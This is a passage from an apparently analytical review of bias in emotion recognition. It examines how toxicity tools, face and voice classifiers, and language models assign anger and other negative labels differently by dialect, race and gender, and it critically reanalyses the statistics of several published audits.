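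The pattern extends beyond those two datasets. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five datasets. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAVE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. It also describes a 2021 test in which a toxicity tool scored a significant number of drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Reclaimed words may therefore cause similar mistakes for other communities.

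Sentiment tools are closer to emotion recognition, since they judge whether a text is positive or negative. Nery, Benevenuto and colleagues (2024) describe biases against AAVE expressions in three widely used sentiment tools, VADER, TextBlob and Flair. Harris and colleagues cite an earlier study in which software identified anger or fear more often in AAVE sentences than in their GAE equivalents. That study is the closest thing to independent support for the audit by Dorn and colleagues.

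In *Dialectic Preference Bias in Large Language Models*, Hassan, Khattak and Seyyed-Kalantari used GPT-4o-mini to translate 5,000 AAVE tweets into standard English, then asked four language models, including Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, for the sentiment of both versions. The models' labels differed between the two versions for 21% to 28% of the tweets. Llama labelled 3,101 of the AAVE tweets negative, but labelled 601 of those neutral or positive in translation. Only 94 tweets went from neutral to negative in translation.

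The translations weren't neutral, however. GPT-4o-mini turned "wake dat ass up" into "wakes up" and replaced an insult with "so difficult", so some of the improvement probably came from politer wording. In another example, the writer thanks God for waking her up and asks for strength because people are "irking" her nerves. Claude labelled it negative in AAVE and positive in translation, and either label is defensible. The study shows that wording influences the models, but without human labels it can't measure how often they are wrong. Roy and Javed (2025), in *NLP Bias and African American English*, proposed a test of newer open models, GPT-OSS and Gemma, that would also measure accuracy.

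Systems can also react to signs of race in ordinary GAE. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's 2018 swap test, most systems gave slightly higher scores for anger, fear and sadness to sentences with African American first names, and 30 of 45 gave them lower scores for joy. A simple comparison model trained only on words from the competition's labelled tweets gave these sentences very slightly lower scores for anger. The more elaborate systems may therefore have picked up the association from other resources, such as emotion lexicons or models trained on large collections of text. If so, better emotion labels alone wouldn't remove it.

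### Dialect prejudice in language models

The clearest evidence that language models react to AAVE itself concerns character traits. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They showed each model a text in AAVE or standard English and measured how strongly it associated adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy" with the writer. In one setting, the two texts had the same meaning and neither mentioned race. For example, the AAVE text might begin "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the standard English text "I am so happy".

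The models associated AAVE with more negative traits, and "aggressive" was among the strongest associations for some of the older ones. When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the answers were much more positive. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then produced only positive traits, although their strongest associations with AAVE were all negative. A model can therefore pass a bias test that names a group and still associate negative traits with how its members write.

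Hofmann and colleagues also tested eight features separately, including habitual "be", "finna" and the spelling "in" for "ing". Each feature triggered the stereotypes on its own, and texts with more features triggered them more strongly. Tests with Appalachian English and with random errors showed that a general bias against dialect or non-standard writing couldn't explain the results. These results make it less likely that profanity is the whole explanation for the errors that Dorn and colleagues found. But calling someone aggressive is a judgment about character, and a model could associate AAVE with aggression without labelling a calm message angry.

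More recent models show a similar prejudice, and it extends beyond American English. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open-weight models on 260 sentences, each in AAVE, standard American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The models had to judge the writer as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. For each adjective, such as "reliable" or "dangerous", the researchers calculated

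*q* = score given the dialect − score given standard American English,

where the score is based on how probable the model finds the adjective after reading the sentence. A positive *q* for "dangerous" means that the dialect made that word more likely.

All ten models associated AAVE and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English, and generally rated Pidgin worst. They rated Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige, better than American English for tenants but worse as the relationship became more personal. The models' prejudice therefore seems to depend on a dialect's prestige as well as its speakers' race. The Nigerian versions may differ from what Nigerians would write, because a language model wrote them and two native speakers of Nigerian English checked them. The adjectives concern suitability for housing, so the study does not show whether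 these models would mislabel people who write in Pidgin as angry more often.

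## Anger labels on faces

Since 2018, audits have found that commercial and research software gives negative labels more often to the faces of Black people and several other groups. Some tests of newer multimodal models (language models that also accept images) have found no racial gap. The results differ partly because most of the studies measured something other than how often software labels a face angry when it shows no anger.

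### Rhue's audits of commercial software

Rhue's 2018 audit used 400 official portraits of NBA players from the 2016–17 season. The players were similar in age, build and clothing, and all looked at the camera, so the photographs varied less than ordinary snapshots would. Besides the twofold gap in Face++'s anger scores described earlier, Rhue found that Microsoft's program gave Black players contempt scores that were, on average, three times those of white players.

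Rhue's article in The Conversation gives the example of two players, Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white. Face++ gave them almost the same smile score, 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100. But it rated Hayward 59.7% happy and 0.13% angry, and Collison 39.2% happy and 27% angry. Microsoft's program rated both men more than 90% happy, though it detected a little contempt in Collison's face and none in Hayward's. A few scores like Collison's can greatly raise a group's average, so "twice as angry" may not describe the typical player.

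A gap in averages can also arise without any bias. Suppose a program gives every unsmiling player an anger score of 10 and every smiling player a score of 1. If 60% of the Black players and 20% of the white players were unsmiling, the averages would be 6.4 and 2.8. To account for this, Rhue used coarsened exact matching, which sorts people into bands (here, by how much they smile) and compares the groups only within each band. Matching would remove the gap in this invented example, but in the real data the gap closed only for Microsoft's program, and only on wide smiles.

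Matching therefore rules out the explanation that the Black players smiled less, but only if the smile scores are accurate. In Rhue's example, those scores came from Face++ itself. If Face++ underestimated Black players' smiles, the Black players in each band were smiling more than the white ones and the true gap is larger than the measured one, whereas if it overestimated their smiles, the true gap is smaller.

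These results are for software from 2018, and Microsoft decided in June 2022 to stop using its emotion-detection features, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business's *Is Race a Factor in Facial Recognition Tech?* (2022).

In *The Anchoring Effect, Algorithmic Fairness, and the Limits of Information Transparency*, Rhue (2024) then tested three commercial programs on two sets of photographs. The programs' scores were highly inconsistent with one another. Rhue also asked people to label the faces after showing them the scores and information about how fairly each program scored different groups. Participants still tended to follow the scores, though less when the emotion was easy to recognise. Rhue found no evidence that they selectively discounted the unfair scores, and some evidence that the extra information made their labels less consistent with the expressions. A human reviewer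 may therefore fail to correct a false anger label, even after a warning that the software is biased.

### Smiling and neutral faces with negative labels

Khan and Stinson tested two research models on FairFace, a collection of 108,000 photographs that annotators had labelled by perceived race. One model was trained on RAF-DB and correctly labelled 89% of its test images. The other was trained on AffectNet and correctly labelled 66%. Both were among the most accurate models for their datasets. For each combination of race and predicted emotion, the researchers sampled up to 50 images and noted whether the person was smiling or had a neutral face.

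The table covers the faces the models labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted. The last column is 100% minus the sum of the other two.

| Observed race | Smiling | Neutral | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% | 43.9% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% | 27.5% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% | 15.8% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% | 10.9% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% | 16.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% | 20.7% |

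The difference from white faces was statistically significant in every case except smiling Latino faces. Faces seen as Middle Eastern did not differ significantly from white faces in their share of smiles, but 51.4% of them were neutral. Black faces did not have the largest share of smiles or of neutral expressions, so the pattern isn't specific to Black people.

Smiling faces make up a larger share of the negative labels in any group that smiles more in its photographs, and this effect alone could produce a gap as large as the one between white and Black faces. Suppose a model gives a negative label to 5% of smiling faces and 50% of frowning ones, whatever the person's race, and never to any other face. In one group of 1,000 photographs, 600 people smile and 200 frown. In another group of 1,000, 800 smile and 160 frown. Smiling faces would make up 23% of the negative labels in the first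 group and 33% in the second, almost exactly the figures for white and Black faces.

The neutral column makes this explanation less likely. Smiling and neutral faces together made up 56% of the negative labels for white people and 84% for Black people. A model with equal error rates would produce both figures only if the ratio of other expressions to smiling and neutral ones were about four times as high among the white faces as among the Black faces. That would be a surprisingly large difference within one photograph collection, so the models probably did misread Black faces more often.

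Even so, these results can't show how much of the misreading involved anger. The models may have labelled neutral faces sad, or many of the smiling faces contemptuous, perhaps because a lopsided smile resembles a smirk. If all the extra errors were like these, the models would wrongly assign negative emotions to Black people more often, but would not mislabel them as angry any more often.

Khan and Stinson also wanted to know whether the training labels were biased. They took 381 images from AffectNet and 380 from RAF-DB, but only 4% showed people with the darkest skin tones, too few to reveal a pattern. This shortage could itself cause errors.

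The high shares of posed images described earlier came from the same samples, and may make a model less reliable on spontaneous anger. The researchers counted a smile as posed if the lips parted and the corners turned up but the cheeks did not rise. For other expressions, they looked for signs such as a recognisable actor, a one-colour background, or a person looking straight at the camera in bright artificial light.

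These rules could label real expressions as posed and posed ones as real, since a delighted person can look at a camera in a well-lit room and someone can pose outdoors. The rule for smiles also treats raised cheeks as a sign of real happiness, which the judo studies call into question. The percentages don't describe the datasets as a whole, because the researchers sampled equal numbers of each emotion, while both datasets contain far more happy faces than any other kind.

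### Gaps by dataset, model and metric

In *Faces of Fairness*, Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor (2025) examined four datasets and seven models. They used the program DeepFace to estimate the age, gender and race of everyone pictured. About 59% of the faces were white, 8% Black and 2% Indian.

Each dataset received a bias score from 0 to 100, averaged over seven statistical measures. AffectNet scored highest at 30.4, followed by RAF-DB (30.1), ExpW (29.5) and Fer2013 (27.9). These differences are small. The score measures how unevenly emotions and groups are distributed, so it doesn't show whether any labels are wrong.

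The paper's counts are more informative about anger. Dividing the number of anger labels in each group by the size of the group gives these approximate shares for the four datasets combined:

| Group | Share of faces labelled angry |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | 11% |
| White | 8% |
| Latino | 8% |
| Black | 7% |
| Asian | 6% |
| Men | 11% |
| Women | 4% |

So the annotators did not label Black faces angry more often than white ones. They could still have labelled the wrong Black faces angry, for example by missing real anger and seeing it in neutral expressions. But a model trained on these datasets couldn't learn a simple rule that Black faces are more often angry, because the labels don't contain that pattern. They do contain a similar pattern for men, whose faces are labelled angry almost three times as often as women's. DeepFace may have exaggerated that difference if it tended to mistake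 angry women for men.

Hosseini and colleagues then trained or fine-tuned the seven models on the combined set of about 405,000 training images and tested them on another 22,858. MobileNet, ResNet and XceptionNet are older image networks, ViT and CLIP use the newer transformer design, and POSTER and CEPrompt are specialised for facial expressions.

POSTER had the highest average accuracy, at 62%. It wrongly labelled 0.7% of happy faces as angry, 2.5% of neutral ones, 8.6% of frightened ones and 18.3% of disgusted ones. The datasets contain more than ten times as many neutral faces as disgusted ones, so at these rates neutral faces would produce more false anger labels in total than disgusted ones would.

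The researchers compared the models' errors across groups using four fairness metrics:

- Equal opportunity compares the shares of angry faces that the model catches.
- Equalised odds compares those shares and also the false positive rates.
- Demographic parity compares how often the model labels each group angry, whether or not the labels are correct.
- Treatment equality compares the ratio of the false negative rate to the false positive rate.

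The next table shows the scores for anger by race, where 0 means no gap.

| Model | Equal opportunity | Equalised odds | Demographic parity | Treatment equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 4.8 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 54.3 |
| ResNet | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 25.4 |
| XceptionNet | 5.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 19.1 |
| ViT | 10.4 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 43.5 |
| CLIP | 13.0 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 9.4 |
| POSTER | 8.0 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 39.4 |
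| CEPrompt | 6.6 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 34.8 |

CLIP has the largest gap in equal opportunity and the smallest in treatment equality. This is possible because treatment equality compares groups on the ratio of missed anger to false anger labels, not on the total number of errors. If a model misses 40% of the anger in one group and labels 2% of its other faces angry, the ratio is 20. If the rates in another group are 60% and 3%, the ratio is also 20. There is then no gap in treatment equality, even though both error rates are 50% higher in the second group. The ratio can also change sharply when the false positive rate is low, since a rise from 1% to 2% halves it.

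Demographic parity has a different weakness, which is clearest for gender. If the scores are differences in percentage points, a model that copied every label perfectly would have a gap of about 7 between men and women for anger, because the annotators labelled more men angry. POSTER scored 6.9 and CEPrompt 7.0. Perfect agreement with the labels would thus count as bias, which is reasonable only if the labels are suspect.

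Hosseini and colleagues calculated each model's overall score by taking its worst emotion on each metric and averaging the results across metrics and across age, gender and race. ViT scored as the most biased (19.0) and ResNet as the least (14.6). Treatment equality strongly affects this ranking because its values are so large. Without it, CLIP would have the highest score and XceptionNet would be the least biased, very slightly ahead of ResNet. The worst emotion was usually not anger, so the ranking is weak evidence about anger in particular.

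None of these scores shows which racial group a model mislabels more often. A gap of 6 in equalised odds could mean more false anger labels on Black faces, more on white faces, or more missed anger in either group. Any bias in the datasets' labels would also affect the scores. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFace's errors may be related to race and advise caution about the absolute sizes of the gaps.

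For anger, the gaps by gender were often larger than those by race. Measured by equal opportunity, the gender gaps ranged from 4.6 for MobileNet to 15.4 for CLIP. The gaps by age were only 0.2 to 3.1, but they are almost no evidence about children or older people because, by DeepFace's estimate, only 0.3% of the faces belonged to people aged 15 or under and 1% to people over 54. If the test images had the same age mix, about 70 of them showed children, whom adult observers more often misjudged as angry if they were Black.

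### How multimodal models read expressions

A user can show a multimodal model a photograph and ask what emotion the face expresses, even if the model has had no special training on labelled expressions. These models learn from large collections of images and text, so their errors may come from captions and stories as well as from emotion datasets. *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias*, by Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues, studies how such models attribute emotions by race, gender and skin tone, which is a separate task from naming the emotion in a photograph.

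*From Bias to Balance*, a project by students at three American high schools, tested GPT-4o, Gemini, PaliGemma and CLIP on three collections of high-resolution photographs. It found that the models mistook anger for disgust 2.1 times as often on Black women's faces as on white women's. This error reduces the number of anger labels Black women receive. A study that pooled negative emotions, as Khan and Stinson's did, wouldn't detect it, because anger and disgust are both negative.

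*Reading Smiles* (Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examines which facial cues models use. It tested ten multimodal models on 3,500 AffectNet images, 500 for each of seven emotions, after marking whether the person's teeth were visible. Teeth were visible in 378 of the happy faces, 196 of the angry ones and 112 of the neutral ones. Averaged over the seven emotions, GPT-4o recognised the emotion in 56% of the faces with visible teeth and 45% of the others. For a smaller model trained specifically on facial expressions, the rates were 46% and 39%.

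The models may not be relying on teeth themselves, because people tend to show their teeth when an expression is strong, and strong expressions are easier to recognise. The researchers also prompted GPT-4o to describe each face's features and to rate its valence and arousal. The features it listed explained 72% of the variation in its valence ratings. Raised eyebrows went with more positive ratings and forehead wrinkles with more negative ones. GPT-4o may not have based its ratings on these features, but the features and ratings do form a consistent pattern.

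The study did not compare racial groups, but its results suggest how a gap could arise. If GPT-4o relies on the brow and forehead, it could rate a relaxed face more negatively when the person has a naturally low brow or a lined forehead. A racial gap would follow if such features were more common in one group's photographs, or if the model detected them less accurately on darker skin. To test this, researchers would need images that vary these facial features and skin tone separately.

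The instructions given to a model can affect its answers as much as the photographs do. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 11,072 images from four datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 62% correct, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored 23%. The two OpenAI models often answered "neutral" when an image was blurry. On the images from AffectNet, GPT-4o scored 13%, about the same as guessing.

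Tsangko and colleagues got far better results from GPT-4o on images from the same dataset. They instructed the model to always answer, even if the image was unclear, which may have stopped it from defaulting to "neutral". They also used seven categories instead of eight and a different selection of images, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference.

A model that answers "neutral" most of the time rarely mislabels faces from any group as angry. On Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored 2 and 3 out of 100 for anger, compared with 49 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An audit under these conditions might find no racial gap in GPT-4o's false anger labels, but a different prompt could reveal one. Auditors of multimodal models therefore need to report the exact prompt and how often the model gave each label.

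### Tests that found no racial gap

The most favourable results come from the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test. Participants see 36 black-and-white photographs of the area around a person's eyes and pick which of four adjectives best describes each person's mental state (University of Rochester, *Common test of mental state understanding is biased*). The original photographs all showed white people. Handley, Kubota and colleagues created a version with 36 Black faces, removing photographs that did not match the original test well enough (*Black "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" task*, 2019).

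OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* summarises a study that gave three models the white, Black and Korean versions of the test:

| Model | White faces | Black faces | Korean faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 94.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4 | 50.0% | 52.8% | 47.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 41.7% | 52.8% | 47.2% |

All three models did best on the Black faces. Each version of the test had only 36 questions, and GPT-4o got four more right for Black faces than for white ones. Allowing for chance, its true accuracy on questions like these could be anywhere from about 3 percentage points lower for Black faces to 25 points higher. The test is too short to rule out a modest gap, although the summary describes the result as an absence of ethnic bias.

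A second study of GPT-4o, *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* by Manzi, Graziano and colleagues, found a gap in the other direction. It used the original test and a multiracial version. GPT-4o outperformed the human participants on upright faces, but was more accurate on white faces than on non-white ones. The human participants showed no such difference, which makes it less likely that the questions about non-white faces were harder.

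We can learn little about anger from either study. The adjectives cover many mental states, and the photographs leave out the mouth, so they can't be used to test whether a model would label a broad smile angry. Critics also argue that people can answer many of the questions by knowing the vocabulary and eliminating unlikely words, which a language model should be especially good at.

EMHIC Global's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?* reports another null result, from a test on whole faces. The test used NimStim, a set of photographs of actors posing emotions, and accuracy did not vary with the actors' race or sex. GPT-4o identified 86% of the expressions correctly, Gemini 2.0 Experimental 84% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74%. GPT-4o's score is almost four times its score on Zhang and colleagues' images.

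Clear poses like these could hide a racial gap, as broad smiles did with Microsoft's program. Even if a test on posed faces finds no racial difference in how a model reads obvious expressions, the model may still treat ambiguous ones differently by race.

A model can also be equally accurate for two groups but falsely label one group as angry more often. Suppose it labels 86 of every 100 faces correctly in each group. In the first group, 2 of the 14 mistakes are false anger labels, and most of the rest are fear mistaken for surprise. In the second, 8 of the 14 are false anger labels, four times as many. EMHIC Global reports that models mistook fear for surprise in 36% to 52% of cases, so errors unrelated to anger can substantially lower an accuracy score.

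A more direct test would use subtle as well as obvious expressions, give each group the same mix of them, and report false anger labels separately. *Comparing Human and VLM Emotion Ratings on AI-Generated Facial Stimuli* (Tae, Park and Choi, 2026) meets the second condition. It compares five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 1,000 human participants on 1,440 artificial faces. The faces are balanced across Black, Caucasian and Korean people, men and women, and six emotions, so no group smiles more often than another. However, the image generator may have drawn anger more strongly on some groups' faces. Human ratings of the same images can help reveal this, although they may reflect the raters' own biases.

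## Anger labels on voices

Most tests of bias in voice systems compare men with women. The systems recognise anger better in women's voices in some datasets and in men's voices in others. Very few tests compare speakers by race or accent, so researchers know much less about false anger labels on voices than on tweets or faces.

### How anger sounds

An angry voice is often higher, louder and faster than a calm one. It may also sound tense or harsh.

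Geng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages*, measured some of these cues in Chinese, German and English recordings. Adjusted for gender and language, the average pitch of angry speech was 4.8 semitones above that of neutral speech, or about a third higher in frequency. Happy speech was 4.6 semitones above neutral, so pitch hardly distinguishes happy speech from angry speech. In the Chinese and German recordings, the passages that listeners picked as most emotional were loudest for anger, followed by happiness. Anger had no significant effect on how fast people spoke.

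Gender and language together accounted for 86% of the variation in average pitch, most of it due to gender. Emotion accounted for only about 8%. Suppose a man's calm voice averages 120 hertz and a woman's averages 200. If anger raises the man's pitch by 4.8 semitones, his voice reaches about 158 hertz, still well below the woman's calm voice. A system that learned what anger sounds like only from men could therefore mistake her ordinary voice for anger. Systems trained on both sexes can learn to allow for this difference. The German recordings came from a single male actor, and emotion had no significant effect on pitch in the English recordings alone.

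Age, language and dialect change the same cues. Smaller vocal tracts and vocal folds give children higher voices, and Chinese uses pitch to distinguish words. Weissler and Boland's *Sounding Like a Stereotype* cites research on AAVE speakers who use falsetto to express indignation, which a system trained on other speakers might not recognise. People may also express emotion in another language as they would in their first. *A Case Study on the Independence of Speech Emotion Recognition* (2021) found that Bangla speakers did this with fear and disgust when speaking English, although its small system recognised anger in both languages and in native and non-native speakers.

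Geng and colleagues found a much larger effect of language. They trained models to classify speech as angry, happy, sad or neutral. A model trained on Chinese classified 91% of Chinese recordings correctly but 63% of German ones, and a model trained on German fell from 99% to 52% on Chinese. The German-trained model also confused anger with happiness more often than human listeners did. Six German listeners who had never learned Chinese got 83% of the Chinese recordings right, so the recordings contained usable cues. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers trained the models on labelled examples from the new language.

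### Men and women

In *Emo-bias*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) made the first large comparison of gender gaps. They tested 15 speech models and one older set of sound features on each of six datasets, for a total of 96 systems. For each emotion, they subtracted the F1 score for men's speech from the score for women's. The table gives approximate results for anger, in percentage points, for most of the better-performing models.

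| Dataset | Speech | Women's F1 minus men's |
|---|---|---|
| MSP-Podcast | English podcasts | +8 to +10 |
| IEMOCAP | English, actors | +3 to +7 |
| MSP-IMPROV | English, actors | −4 to +7 |
| CREMA-D | English, actors | −2 to +4 |
| BIIC-Podcast | Mandarin podcasts | +1 on average |
| BIIC-NNIME | Mandarin, actors | −5 to −10 |

F1, like precision, depends on how common anger is, so a higher F1 for women doesn't mean that the system gives them fewer false anger labels. Suppose a system catches 60% of angry clips and wrongly labels 10% of the other clips as angry, for both men and women. If 30% of the women's clips and 15% of the men's are angry, F1 will be 0.65 for women and 0.55 for men. That gap is as large as the one in MSP-Podcast, even though the system's error rates are the same for both groups.

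The study's analysis suggests that something like this may have happened. In the acted datasets, the gaps were usually larger for emotions whose frequency differed more between men and women. The correlation was 0.59 to 1.00 for MSP-IMPROV, but that dataset has only four emotions, so a high correlation could easily arise by chance. It was weaker for the two podcast datasets, at 0.22 to 0.62. A model can also learn from such an imbalance to label one sex angry more often, and F1 can't distinguish that from the arithmetic effect.

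The Mandarin datasets had a clearer pattern than the English ones. Systems trained on them tended to recognise pleasant emotions better in women and unpleasant ones better in men. In BIIC-Podcast, F1 for happiness was about 29 points higher for women, while F1 for neutral speech was about 25 points higher for men. There were only two Mandarin datasets, so the pattern could come from how researchers collected and labelled the recordings rather than from anything about Mandarin speakers.

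### When fairness does not transfer

A company may test a system on one dataset and then use it on very different callers. In *Is It Still Fair?*, Upadhyay, Chien and Lee (2025) examined this by training systems mainly on MSP-Podcast and testing them on both that dataset and BIIC-Podcast, which is in Taiwanese Mandarin. Each system judged whether a clip was angry. Its score was the average of the percentage of angry clips and the percentage of other clips that the system classified correctly, so guessing would give 50%.

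| Method of adapting to Mandarin | English: men | English: women | Mandarin: men | Mandarin: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few labelled examples | 74% | 71% | 58% | 70% |
| Adversarial training | 70% | 70% | 64% | 48% |
| Matching speech sounds | 65% | 68% | 58% | 72% |

The gaps were at most about 3 points in English and between 12 and 16 points in Mandarin. Two methods did better on women's voices and the third on men's, so a small gap in English doesn't help predict whether a system will do worse on women's or men's voices in Mandarin.

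The researchers then gave some training examples more weight to make the third system fairer. For anger, this reduced the gap in equalised odds, which covers both missed and false labels, from 0.38 to 0.17 in English but only from 0.46 to 0.42 in Mandarin. But the difference in how often the system labelled men and women as angry fell by about 0.2 in both languages, so the paper's conclusion that fairness did not transfer is too strong for that measure. The exact figures should also be treated with caution, because the paper reports two sets of results for the reweighted system on Mandarin anger, and women score higher in one and men in the other.

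### Language models that listen

Some language models take speech directly and answer questions about it. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (Pang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on television dialogue in English, Japanese and German. With speech alone, the average difference between men's and women's false positive rates ranged from 1.5 points for GPT-4o-mini-audio and Ultravox to 4.3 points for Qwen2-Audio. Adding a transcript made GPT-4o-mini-audio more accurate but slightly increased its overall gender gap.

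These differences are averages over seven emotions and don't show which sex had more errors. A model that wrongly labelled men angry 10 points more often, and had no gap for the other six emotions, would have an average difference of only 1.4 points. The results therefore don't rule out a large gap for anger.

Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, tested newer models with a swap test. They used synthetic speech to produce the same 120 emotionally neutral sentences in 24 voices that differed in gender, age and accent. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 correctly identified the speaking style in 71% of the recordings with female voices and 65% with male voices. Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live did so in 73% and 68%, respectively. The paper gives no separate results for anger.

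It also tested accents only by asking the models questions about what the speaker had said. Gpt-realtime-2 answered 94% of the questions correctly for General American voices and 88% for Mandarin-accented ones. A model that understands an accent less well may also misjudge the speaker's tone, but this test didn't measure that. All the voices came from one synthesiser, which may render some accents less naturally than others.

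Asking a model to identify an accent doesn't show whether accent affects its answers. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), the best of three models identified the right accent in 25% of recordings, compared with 17% by chance, and the right gender in 98%. It could still respond differently to accents it can't identify, much as text models associate AAVE with negative traits even when nobody mentions race.

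### Race

Lin, Tsai and colleagues surveyed more than 400 studies of speech technology in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026). The studies they list as comparing errors by race are about transcription. When they say that automated emotion analysis has misread Black people as angrier, they cite Rhue's 2018 audit, which tested faces. They also describe *Emo-bias* as covering racial groups, but that study compared only men and women.

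*Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition* (Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller, 2026) comes closest to testing whether anger labels on voices differ by race. It uses CREMA-D, in which 91 actors speak 12 set sentences in six emotions (*EMO-SUPERB*, 2024). Since everyone says the same sentences, differences in wording can't explain a gap between groups.

Ogunnubi and colleagues first trained two speech models, HuBERT and WavLM, to recognise the emotions. They then trained a small model to predict the size of the errors from the actor's race, ethnicity, sex and age, together with features of the recording. The weights it learned indicate how strongly each attribute is linked to error when the others stay the same. These are the weights for anger, without their signs:

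| Attribute | HuBERT | WavLM | Group with more error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.075 | 0.060 | Actors who are not white |
| Age | 0.041 | 0.030 | Actors aged 20 to 35 |
| Sex | 0.004 | 0.025 | Women |
| Ethnicity | 0.005 | 0.007 | Hispanic actors |

Race had the largest weight for anger in both models. But the researchers describe the effects of race as weak overall, and the weights for sex on happiness were much larger, at 0.14 and 0.18. They give no margins of error for the weights, so the racial difference could be due to chance. The "not white" category also combines Black actors with all other nonwhite actors.

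The error measure rises both when a model misses real anger and when it detects anger that isn't there. For neutral speech, race had a weight of 0.080 in both models, with more error for white actors. If the models had often labelled other actors' calm voices as angry, they would probably have made more errors on those actors' neutral speech instead. Missed anger is therefore at least as plausible an explanation as false anger labels.

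The training data probably also included every actor, because the researchers split the recordings at random instead of reserving some actors for testing. Gaps could be larger for voices outside the training data.

Transcription could add errors in systems that turn speech into text before judging emotion. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) found that Black speakers had the highest word error rate in all nine models it tested, although for Whisper-large-v3 the difference from white speakers was within the margin of error. Wrong words might make a calm message look angry or hide anger, but the study didn't test emotion.

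No published test seems to measure how often a voice system labels calm Black speakers angry compared with calm white speakers. Results for tweets and faces can't be used to estimate this rate, because word choice and skin tone aren't part of the sound of a voice. A direct test would need many Black and white speakers, recordings of each person both calm and angry, and separate counts of false and missed anger. To separate the effects of dialect and race, it would need both AAVE speakers and Black speakers of General American English. A swap test would be difficult because voice conversion changes more than the group cue and leaves traces in the recording.

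### Listeners and the "angry Black woman"

People's judgments matter because they become training labels. Weissler and Boland studied whether the American stereotype of the "angry Black woman", which portrays Black women as hostile and overbearing, affects how listeners hear emotion. Two women from San Diego, a Black speaker of AAVE and a white speaker of mainstream American English, each recorded 24 emotionally neutral words in happy, neutral and angry tones. One hundred Americans then judged the speaker's race and emotion from single words. The table shows how often they chose "angry".

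| Speaker's tone | White speaker | Black speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 2% | 7% |
| Neutral | 14% | 16% |
| Angry | 42% | 23% |

The researchers had predicted that listeners would hear more anger in the Black speaker's neutral voice, but the difference was only 2 points. Listeners were much less likely to recognise her anger when she tried to sound angry. If annotators judged voices this way, most of the resulting errors in the training labels for Black speakers would be missed anger, and a smaller number would be happy speech labelled as angry.

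Emotion affected how listeners judged race. They were most likely to identify the white speaker as white when she sounded happy, and the Black speaker as Black when she sounded neutral or angry. This fits the stereotype, and repeating the experiment with undergraduates produced the same patterns.

However, listeners often thought the Black speaker was white, so a stereotype about Black women couldn't have affected those judgments. *Sounding Black* found that listeners assigned more stereotypes of Black Americans to speakers who sounded more stereotypically Black, but only if they thought the speaker was Black. With only one speaker from each group, the difference in recognised anger may also just mean that one woman was better at acting angry.

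## Emotions that language models attribute by gender, religion and race

In emotion attribution, the model gets only a situation and the name of a group, whereas tweets, photographs and recordings contain something a person expressed. If the model predicts anger more often for one group in the same situations, the difference comes from what it associates with that group.

The group can appear in the prompt in several ways, which determine who gets the anger label:

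| Role of the group in the prompt | Example | Whose emotion the model names |
|---|---|---|
| Person described | What would a Black man feel if a friend spread rumours about him? | The Black man's |
| Persona that reacts | Pretend you are a Black man. How do you react to this headline? | The Black persona's |
| Persona that observes | As a Black man, what emotion do you think this scenario involves? | That of someone in the scenario |

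When a model answers as a persona who is observing someone else, it may label that other person angry, so its answers don't show whether it associates the persona's own group with being angry.

### Anger for men and sadness for women

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues told five models to answer as a man or as a woman and to name, in one word, the main emotion they would feel in each of 7,586 events. The events came from ISEAR, the student survey also used in the nationality studies. The models were three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral-7B and GPT-4, and the researchers collected the answers in January and February 2024. They used three wordings of the persona instruction, which made 113,790 prompts per gender across the five models.

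The models answered "anger" for men 13,173 times (11.6% of the prompts) and for women 7,042 times (6.2%). They answered "sadness" more often for women (9.3%) than for men (6.1%). They also attributed frustration and pride more often to men, and fear and joy more often to women. The table gives the share of prompts that each model answered with "anger", calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | As a man | As a woman | Ratio |
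|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.4% | 8.9% | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 10.4% | 3.9% | 2.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 14.4% | 2.8% | 5.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.7% | 11.5% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4 | 7.1% | 3.9% | 1.8 |

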